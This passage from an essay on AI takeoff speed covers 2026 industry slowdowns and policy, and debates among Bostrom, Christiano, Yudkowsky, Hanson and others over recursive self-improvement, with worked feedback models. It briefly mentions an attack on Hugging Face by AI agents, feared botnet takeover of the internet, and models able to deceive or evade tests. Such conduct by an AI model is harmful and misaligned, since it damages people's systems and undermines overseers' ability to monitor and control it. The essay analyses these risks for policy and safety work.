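ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without an agreement with China and keep its lead. This is plausible for a modest slowdown. Over many years, though, a country that kept building AI could catch up with one that had nearly stopped, even if it had nobody left to copy.

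### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the behavior one would expect from the example with a determined rival.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they warned that automating AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They also wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

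The attack on Hugging Face happened the same month and helped persuade Amodei to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

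The four biggest AI developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers are following comparable standards. It wants developers to share standards.

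Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. The company also moved more than 100 employees from improving capabilities to safety and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

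Another of Anthropic's measures could matter more if takeoff is fast. For 14 days after it finishes training a model, the company will not use that model for research into the capabilities of the next one. This changes little today, when a new model takes months. But however fast research becomes, it would allow at most 26 rounds a year of one model helping to build the next. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would reduce this to between four and six. A waiting period does not limit how much better each model can be than the last, so a few very large improvements could still add up to an intelligence explosion.

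Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, thinks that sincere worry about AI is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest". He has worked on AGI for many years and rejects Yudkowsky's view that it would kill everyone. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that is ahead can benefit from an agreement that holds everyone else back. But self-interest is a weaker explanation for why a company would delay its own model before others have promised to do the same.

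Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks spreading these practices does not justify the speedup, because he considers even Anthropic's woefully inadequate. If he is right, competitors who copy them are still unsafe and are also developing AI faster.

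Others have warned about the danger without promising to slow down at all. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people could lose control of self-improving AI and that the industry needed to change course. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted in Common Dreams, replied that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it.

These events support premise 3 in its basic form. The companies took the costs seriously enough to lose weeks of work, but none of them gave up. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

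### What governments did

According to Goertzel, the White House pushed back against Amodei's September essay, and Beijing called it fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, the White House nevertheless reached a voluntary accord on superintelligence with six companies.

On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. These measures could catch a dangerous system earlier, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

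Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create an agency to oversee the technology. In November, Sanders was still urging Congress to act and also wanted a national moratorium on data centres.

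Amodei's proposals fall between the accord and the ban. He wants a law that lets regulators block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards do not match its capabilities. However, Chan and colleagues warn that a government could misuse badly written rules to slow down every company except one it favours.

We cannot tell from a few months of evidence what governments would do after a serious disaster. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, and Amodei describes its economic damage as minimal, yet it helped prompt a public change of position across the industry. An attack that cut off a city's electricity for weeks might well lead to a binding law. Premise 3 is therefore much safer as a forecast for the next year or two than as a claim that no social cost could ever stop the work.

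### What a few extra years would buy

Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in November that the debate about pacing matters less than people think. If some level of AI capability sets off an intelligence explosion, slower progress will still reach it. Halving the pace might move the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030, which he calls "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a catastrophe. He argues that only a complete halt could prevent it. Smith is slightly more optimistic than Vinge, since he thinks frightened governments could arrange a slowdown, but not a halt.

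He also doubts that safety researchers could use the time well. They would fall behind as soon as progress became explosive, and a superintelligent AI would decide its own goals.

Amodei would instead use the time to study today's models and make them safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers had nothing useful to study. Today's models can do both, and he believes that even "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time. Companies would fix weaknesses in how they monitor and contain their systems, and researchers would work on alignment, on understanding what happens inside models, and on tests that a model cannot evade.

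Whether a few years' delay is a minor loss depends on how much safer it makes the launch of superintelligence. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, as in one of Bostrom's examples. Five more years would reduce it to about 12 per cent, preventing roughly 650 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. About 310 million people would die of ordinary causes during the delay, and an earlier superintelligence could have saved only some of them. But if Smith is right that safety research done before the intelligence explosion would be useless once it began, the risk would not fall and the delay would lead to more deaths.

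Nobody yet knows how well lessons from today's models would apply to a superintelligence, but some preparations are useful either way. A country could build vaccine factories, repair the software that runs its power grid, and pass laws about who may command military AI. Chan and colleagues note that such legal and physical safeguards can take years to establish. Slower change would also be easier on workers. In the occupation with a million people, five more years would let another 125,000 retire instead of losing their jobs.

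Smith's dates also depend on governments slowing everything by the same amount and then doing nothing once the explosion starts. Amodei suggests checkpoints, where a developer could not take a model past a certain level of capability without evidence that it was safe. OpenAI proposes something similar and would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, raising the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under such rules, the delay would last as long as the safety work took, which might be much longer than five years. The rules would also have to hold even though every developer would know that the first to break them might gain an enormous advantage.

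## Whether a large prize makes takeoff faster or more gradual

According to Premise 4, the prize speeds up the work by drawing in money and talent. More researchers and computers usually do help, but their effect on takeoff depends on when they arrive. If investors wait until AI is near the human level, their money will speed up the takeoff. If they invest much earlier, their money will mostly make AGI arrive sooner, and they may have little left to add during the takeoff.

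### Bostrom's equation

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a project applies 100 units of effort a year and each point of improvement takes 50 units, the system improves by two points a year. If the effort triples, it improves by six points a year, but if recalcitrance triples too, the rate stays at two.

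Bostrom expects effort to rise steeply around the human level. A project that gets that far has shown that its approach works, so more people want to fund it and join it. Later, the system itself makes most of the improvements (see premise 5).

He also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low at that point. A system that understood text as well as a person but read much faster could quickly learn a great deal from the internet. If it needed little hardware, its developers could cheaply buy much more.

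### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, who studies how AI is likely to develop, found this case for a fast takeoff weak. She expects developers to use up such easy gains before they reach the human level. A system learns to read by reading, so it would probably have read most of the internet long before it understood text as well as a person does. She was right about this, since developers trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far from AGI. Similarly, if extra hardware is cheap and useful, a sensible project will already have bought it. Any such gains that remain can also be made only once.

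Grace accepted that success would attract more effort, but pointed out that many projects attract more money without coming close to rivalling the rest of the world in producing what they need. She wanted Bostrom to estimate how much the effort would grow and when the system would take over from its builders. Without such estimates, she saw little in the argument to distinguish AI from other promising technologies.

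Another reader of the book noted that the money a human-level system could earn would transform the prospects of nine people working in a basement. It would matter much less to a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have plenty. Bostrom's account therefore suits a small, unknown project better than a well-funded one.

### What a tenfold rise in spending buys

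An example shows how much a surge of money might do. Suppose each equal step in capability needs twice the research input of the last, so a project that doubles its spending every year gains one step a year. Now suppose the project's success attracts investors, so that it spends ten times what it had planned and keeps doubling from there.

| Year after the surge | Steps gained without the surge | Steps gained with the surge |
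|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3.5 |
| Second | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | 1.2 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1.1 |

The project ends up about 3.3 steps ahead of where it would have been, because ten is about 2 to the power of 3.3. It then returns to gaining one step a year, so the surge does not permanently speed up progress.

If spending stays at the new level instead of continuing to double, the advantage disappears. The project gains 3.5 steps in the first year, 0.9 in the second and 0.6 in the third. After six years, it is slightly behind a project that never had a surge but kept doubling its spending.

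In this example, a surge of money at the moment of AGI produces a fast takeoff only if superintelligence is already quite close. If superintelligence is three steps from AGI, the surge shortens takeoff from three years to less than nine months. If it is ten steps away, takeoff shortens from ten years to 6.7 years.

The result also depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each step needed only 10% more input than the last, a tenfold rise in spending would eventually put the project 24 steps ahead. Bostrom's argument is much more convincing in that case.

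### Why the money might come early

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues the opposite, that a large prize makes takeoff more gradual. He thinks weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. His basic reasoning is that a somewhat worse AGI would be easier to build and would have almost as large an effect.

He applies this to investment in a longer essay from the same year, *Takeoff Speeds*. Suppose a company can raise enough money to build an AGI powerful enough to take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could probably have raised half as much to build a system that would merely transform it, and then made enormous profits for six months. The same applies to weaker systems before that. If investors see these opportunities, they will spend heavily long before AGI, and researchers will use up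 the easy improvements. Each further advance will then take a lot of work, so no project will be able to leap far ahead cheaply.

In the example, the tenfold surge therefore happens well before AGI. AGI arrives about 3.3 years sooner, but progress during takeoff is no faster than it would otherwise have been. So a larger prize can bring AGI forward without making takeoff faster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) gives two related reasons to expect gradual change. J. Storrs Hall argues that an AI seeking power would do better to specialise and sell its services, as most ambitious people do, than to work alone, because alone it would have to outpace a world economy of seven billion people. Anders Sandberg argues that growing knowledge forces people to specialise, so a small group lacks the experts to get far ahead in every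 field and would no longer be small if it hired them.

Sandberg's point is weaker if one AI system can do the work of many specialists. It applies best to the period before AGI, when a developer still needs human experts.

### A "slow" takeoff that is still fast

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output currently doubles about every 25 years, which means growth of just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require the whole world to grow by 19 per cent a year, about twice the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the late twentieth century.

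AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, compares this definition with Bostrom's. For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's standard. From here on, "gradual" means slow in Christiano's sense.

A gradual takeoff could still take only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that the researcher Tom Davidson expects it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within another year.

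Christiano's test also measures the economy, which may change much more abruptly than AI does. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a small, fast-growing AI sector would barely affect GDP until it was nearly as large as the rest of the economy.

Suppose AI produces 0.5 per cent of world output, AI output grows fivefold each year, and the rest of the economy grows by 3 per cent a year. World output then grows by 5 per cent in the first year, 12 per cent in the second, 45 per cent in the third and 148 per cent in the fourth. It doubles within a single year before it has doubled over any complete four-year period, so this takeoff fails Christiano's test even though the AI sector's growth rate never changed.

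### Yudkowsky's thresholds

In a 2021 online debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that weaker AI would come first but denied that it had to be nearly as useful as the stronger AI that followed. If value appears only when a system crosses some threshold, systems just below it may earn little, and large eventual profits need not attract early investment.

One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, a single starting neutron produces a total of about 1,000 before the reaction dies out. If each leads on average to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing, and one neutron becomes about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. A very small difference between two piles can therefore determine whether the chain reaction sustains itself.

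His other main example is the Wright Flyer, the first powered aeroplane to make a controlled flight. The Wright brothers had built earlier prototypes, but none could fly under its own power, even slowly. Similarly, an AI system with 19 of the 20 ideas it needs might have much less than 95 per cent of the finished system's effect.

Yudkowsky also doubts that investors would fund the right research. AI research as a whole could be crowded while the method that leads to AGI remained neglected. Someone might then spend $1 billion on that method before anyone else had spent $100 million. Before the atomic bomb, governments spent huge sums on weapons but very little of it on nuclear physics.

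Regulation could also keep the profits from weaker systems small. If AI designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, patients still have to wait years for trials and approval. Yudkowsky therefore thinks world output might stay close to its usual trend until an AI system becomes powerful enough to ignore human rules.

These objections apply even if capability improves smoothly. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 might lead to a minor research paper, whereas the rise from 66 to 200 would transform society. Someone who knew the right measure could draw a smooth curve through both, but most people would see nothing important and then an enormous change.

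### Christiano's answer

Christiano replies that the Wright Flyer was not immediately important. It could carry a person only a short distance, and aircraft needed much more work and money before they changed how people travelled. Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the debate, suggests that AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight, for example in AlexNet, a 2012 program that was far better than its predecessors at recognising images. On this view, AI is now in the long period of improvement that follows.

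Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument, but he thinks they changed less at first than people suppose. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thinks it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more before nuclear weapons delivered significantly more destruction per dollar than ordinary weapons.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about why people achieved so much more than chimpanzees with similar brains. Christiano says that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could make a large difference. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argues, so they would not leave such an easy improvement unused for long. Yudkowsky answers that the human case shows that a fairly small change in design can produce very broad abilities. He is right, but this doesn't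 show whether a similar improvement remains for AI companies to find.

Progress in the board game Go is better evidence about the effect of investment. Christiano estimates that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then built a program about 3,200 points stronger than the best one from 2012, making roughly 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years. Christiano allows for some exaggeration in the ratings and guesses that DeepMind was about ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

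Yudkowsky counts this very large jump in his favour. But Christiano points out that few people had invested in Go before. The work had moved from individual programmers to a large laboratory with far more computing power, and a sudden increase in resources can produce big gains in a neglected field. Bostrom's mechanism clearly worked here. It would work for AGI if the crucial research were as neglected as Go had been, but not if companies had already spent heavily on it.

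Both men's positions are more moderate than the labels suggest. Christiano defends gradual takeoff but, according to Astral Codex Ten, still puts the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

### The record since 2023

In 2021, Christiano expected companies to spend hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of dollars a year on AI before it became powerful enough to end the world. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending since then has fit Christiano's view better. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, when much of it had little to do with AI. According to Tom's Hardware, they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly because of AI.

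The surge that Bostrom expected around the human level therefore began much earlier, when AI could write a passable essay. This also supports Grace's objection, since today's leading projects are large and well known.

Capabilities have grown fairly steadily over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score was about 126 in March 2023, 142 in December 2024, 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress became about 90 per cent faster after April 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year.

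This resembles the example in which spending has to keep multiplying to buy equal steps. Planned spending rose by 77 per cent in 2026, but the ECI kept rising at about its previous rate. The comparison is rough, because new data centres take time to affect research and better algorithms also raise the score. The acceleration in 2024 shows that the rate can change, though it was nothing like the sudden leap Yudkowsky has in mind.

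But AI's usefulness could still jump at certain thresholds even if its scores rise steadily. AI went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in 16 months, a period in which the ECI would have risen by only about 20 points at its usual pace. A modest improvement in general capability seems to have been enough to produce this shift. However, the shift was not sudden, and investors had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of it.

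Yudkowsky named programming as a likely place for a sudden jump in income because it is lightly regulated. Christiano's tentative guess was that income from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, would start below $10 million a year and double each year, reaching no more than about $320 million in 2026. That now looks far too low for AI coding tools in general. Anthropic alone, whose models are popular with programmers, was taking in more than $65 billion a year by July, according to Reuters.

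Christiano also expected competition to erode the profit margins of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, to $96 billion. Revenue is not the same as margin, but Nvidia has stayed far ahead of rivals that had strong incentives to catch up. This supports Yudkowsky's point that a valuable prize does not guarantee that several competitors will reach it together.

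World output is not yet growing fast enough to double in four years, so Christiano's test remains undecided. If a superintelligence capable of doubling output within a year arrived in the next three years, there would hardly be time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff would then be fast by his definition, even though people had invested early.

### How much more money there is

The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is about 0.6 per cent of world output (roughly $120 trillion a year). A further tenfold rise would bring it to 6 per cent. That is possible, especially if governments came to see AI as a matter of survival. When its spending on the Second World War peaked, the United States was devoting roughly two-fifths of its output to the war. But a hundredfold rise would take 60 per cent of world output, so spending can probably rise tenfold only once more.

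In the doubling example, one more tenfold rise in spending would add 3.3 steps. A sudden surge would probably add fewer, because money cannot immediately create chip factories or experienced researchers. If the surge doubled the price of chips, ten times the money would buy only five times as many, adding 2.3 steps. Christiano similarly expected investment to grow until the supply of skilled people limited it.

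A single project could grow faster than the field as a whole. If four equally large developers merged, or a government combined them, the joint project would have four times the resources of each, worth two steps in the example. A company that used a third of its chips for research could triple that share by no longer serving customers. Neither change requires new chips, so both could happen within weeks, which makes them the most plausible ways for the prize to cause a sudden acceleration close to AGI.

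Spending could not keep rising at its current pace for long. At 77 per cent growth a year, it would reach 6 per cent of today's world output in about four years. If AGI takes longer than that, the growth in outside money will probably be slowing by the time takeoff begins. Progress would then slow too, unless better algorithms or the AI systems' own contribution to research made up the difference.

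## When more intelligence speeds up its own growth

If outside spending on AI can rise only about tenfold more, a long acceleration would have to come from the AI systems themselves. Premise 5 is that more intelligent systems speed up the development of still more intelligent ones. AI can clearly help with AI research, but research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

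### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares an AI system improving itself to investing money. The system can use its intelligence to find better algorithms or design faster chips, which then make it more intelligent. Whether its growth speeds up depends on how much intelligence it gains for the work it puts in.

In what Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", returns shrink so quickly that self-improvement stops almost as soon as it begins. For example, if the gain is the logarithm of the work, a system that does 1,000 units of work on itself gains the ability to do 3 more. If it uses those 3 units to improve itself too, its total gain rises from 3 to about 3.001.

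With better returns, AI might grow as the world economy has for many decades, with each gain leading to a slightly larger one. Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the world's intellectual work. With much higher returns, a system could improve enormously in a short time by rewriting its software or buying more hardware, before anyone had built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects high returns because an AI system could use its gains to increase its own intelligence. People have used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further gains, but they have never been able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He therefore expects an AI system to improve much faster than civilisation has.

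This is a good reason to expect some difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference would be. A system that can rewrite its own software gains little if few improvements remain. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. It can process its own code and become slightly faster, but then it can't improve itself any further.

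### Hanson's many small improvements

Since 2008, the economist Robin Hanson has disputed Yudkowsky's prediction of a "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as defining this as a fast, local increase in capability that takes weeks or hours, where "local" means that one AI system leaves all the others far behind. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky a more than 10 per cent chance, that a single hand-coded system would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful.

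One of Hanson's examples is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this is because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

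Hanson thinks the same is true of AI. In his view, a system's abilities come mostly from its knowledge and computing power, and much less from brilliant design ideas. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reprints fifteen of Hanson's reasons for doubting a local explosion. One is that high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance in 60 years of AI research. Another is that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, which conflicts with Amodei's account of biology. Hanson states these reasons very briefly, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites often support them less strongly than he implies.

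Yudkowsky replies that knowledge spreads between countries, so poorer countries can catch up by importing it. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that improved human brains, and they fell further behind. If AI systems had very different designs, or their developers kept improvements secret, the leader could pull further ahead in the same way.

Today's language models fit Hanson's emphasis on knowledge and computing power fairly well, since they learn from vast amounts of text using many chips. But he also thought digital copies of human brains would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, and neither approach produced these models.

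Hanson's argument is also mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. It is much weaker against the possibility that the whole field accelerates, and he has predicted that AI could make the world economy double in a month to a year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows how an entire field can sustain an acceleration that no single company could.

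Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at the other. If neither company benefited from the other's improvements, each one's gains would shrink from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. Because they do benefit, each unit of improvement leads to 1.1 more across the two companies. Progress could therefore be spread over many parts and many firms, as Hanson expects, while each round of gains is still larger than the last.

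### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Ed Felten offered a different objection in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, much more intelligent systems might be only slightly better at designing AI.

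Felten supposes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A system with an intelligence of 1,000 might gain 3 points a year, and one with an intelligence of a million might gain 6, so a thousandfold increase in intelligence would only double the speed of progress. Over a time *T*, intelligence would grow roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion.

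The mathematics is correct, but it depends on measuring progress in points per year. If the first system improved by 3 *per cent* a year and the second by 6 per cent, intelligence would grow faster than any exponential curve.

Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for chess, a 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time, so the same record is a straight line in Elo points and an exponential curve in odds. We can't tell from chess which scale better represents the ability to do AI research. Felten finds diminishing returns very plausible but accepts that nobody can be sure. His example shows that self-improvement does not automatically lead to an intelligence explosion, which is enough to rebut Good's claim that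 one would "unquestionably" follow.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues analyze this whole loop, so they don't have to choose a scale for intelligence. If a different scale makes capability look twice as responsive to algorithms, it also makes research look half as responsive to capability, and the two changes cancel.

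They measure algorithms by their efficiency. If a model of a given capability once needed 1,000 chips to train and now needs 500 for the same time, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. They measure each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. With human labour, chips and data held fixed, AI progress keeps accelerating if

*s* + *c* × *d* > 1.

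Here *s* is the self-feedback of algorithms, the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of finding new ones. It is high if each discovery suggests many others and low if the remaining ideas are hard to find. The effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability is *c*, and the effect of capability on the pace of discovery is *d*. The product *cd* is the strength of the feedback loop through AI.

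Suppose *s* is 0.4, *c* is 1.2 and *d* is 0.4. The total is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.88, so the acceleration dies out. If *d* is 0.6 instead, the total is 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.12, and progress keeps accelerating.

The threshold is 1 because a larger stock of algorithms needs larger additions to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose efficiency is 100 and is rising by 50 a year. When it reaches 200, it has to rise by 100 a year to keep growing at 50 per cent. With a total of 0.88 it rises by about 92 a year, and with a total of 1.12 it rises by about 109.

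The table shows what happens over ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain, if growth starts at 50 per cent a year.

| Total feedback | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 22% a year | 22 years |
| 1 | 50% a year | 14 years |
| 1.12 | 115% a year | 9 years |

Below the threshold, algorithms still improve, but more slowly. Crossing it makes little difference at first, and growth in the table looks gradual for years on both sides. If the total stayed at 1.12, efficiency would become infinite after about 17 years, compared with two years for a total of 2. Yudkowsky once claimed that a self-improving AI should "either flatline or blow up", because only a narrow range of returns would look gradual to people. That claim is reasonable if the total is likely to be far from 1, and weak if it is likely to be close.

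Burtsev derives a similar threshold and points out that rapid progress doesn't prove that AI has crossed it. In his simplest model, more money and researchers speed up progress without changing whether it feeds on itself. In the example, enough extra outside effort to double the initial growth rate would halve all three times in the table without changing the total feedback. A surge of investment could therefore make progress in the 0.88 case faster for many years than in the 1.12 case without the surge.

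### When AI does all the research

Researchers often use a single number, *r*, to describe how quickly research gets harder. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call a closely related quantity the return to research.

Suppose AI systems have taken over all the research and run on a fixed number of chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets those chips do twice as much research per year. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.587 times as much research as the last. Because the research also goes twice as fast, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before (1.587 / 2).

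If *r* is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.378 times as much research as the last. The AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, but the next one still takes them 19 per cent longer.

These small differences add up. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about four and a half years at an *r* of 1.5, ten years at an *r* of 1, and almost 25 years at an *r* of 0.8.

This assumes that twice as many AI researchers make discoveries twice as fast. In practice, some might repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. If doubling their number raised the pace of discovery by only 41 per cent, progress would still accelerate with an *r* of 1.5, but each doubling would take only 11 per cent less time than the last. Economists estimate *r* from past research, so it already includes some of this loss, which is why the effect is not larger.

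While people still do part of the research, an *r* just above 1 is not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. If a 1 per cent improvement in software raises total research effort by only 0.5 per cent, for example, *r* has to exceed 2. The loop can therefore become stronger as AI takes over more of the work, even if *r* stays the same.

### What can weaken the loop

The loop can also weaken, because the elasticities may change. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several inputs that could hold back AI research once intelligence is plentiful.

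Human judgement is one of them. AI might write code and run experiments long before it can tell which are worth running. If people still had to choose the experiments, adding AI workers would mostly give them more results to read. In the worked example, lowering *d* from 0.6 to 0.4 turns acceleration into a slowdown.

AI researchers also need chips. They use some chips to think and others to test their ideas, so with a fixed supply, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, but someone still has to train the final model, and some algorithms are useful only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which

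capability = (the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute) × training compute.

If training compute is 5 and efficiency rises from 2 to 4, capability doubles from 10 to 20. Once efficiency reaches 5, capability is 25 and better algorithms can't raise it further, so more progress requires more chips.

They cite evidence that algorithms have improved more at large scales than at small ones. But this may be because companies expected to have more chips every year and looked for algorithms that would use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on the chips they already have. So judging from the past could lead us to overestimate how much a chip shortage would slow a future intelligence explosion.

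High-quality data could run out too. AI systems might make their own, for example by designing practice problems with answers that a computer can check. Such problems are easier to design for programming than for diplomacy.

AI may also speed up only some steps in building a model. The remaining steps then limit the total gain, as with the carpenter and her tables. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to cause "growth spurts", in which AI research accelerates for a while and then slows until AI learns to improve the remaining steps.

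Finally, feedback takes time, which Yudkowsky illustrates with the first nuclear reactor. In 1942, each neutron in the reactor led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on a small share of neutrons that are released after a delay. If the immediately released neutrons alone had produced the same average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

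In AI, a long training run causes a similar delay, because an improved algorithm cannot help with research until a new model uses it. Suppose each gain leads to another that is 1.5 times as large, one development cycle later. By Burtsev's reasoning, the extra progress can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year if a cycle takes six months, or about 130-fold if it takes one month, however many researchers there are. The waiting period that Amodei wants between models would lengthen the cycle, but it would do less to slow improvements that need no new training run, such as cheaper ways of running an existing model.

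### Fast progress with little benefit

The condition on *s* + *c* × *d* depends only on how algorithms and AI capability affect each other, not on how much intelligence is worth to society. Proof that superintelligence would cure every disease would therefore be no reason to expect a fast takeoff. Evidence that AI research will accelerate also doesn't show that the results will benefit anyone.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones speed up AI's own improvement. AI could become superb at making training runs cheaper, where a computer can quickly check whether an idea worked, while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or resolving a border dispute.

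They show that progress in algorithms can accelerate while progress in broad capabilities does not. Suppose total feedback in AI research is 1.12, but each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.2 per cent less responsive to further gains. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92, which is below the threshold. AI research accelerates, while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows ever more slowly in percentage terms. This would not be a takeoff as defined here, which requires a superintelligence far better than people in practically every field.

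AI could also have enormous social value without speeding up its own growth. For example, a company might build AI that designs excellent antibiotics and saves millions of lives every year, but doesn't help design better AI.

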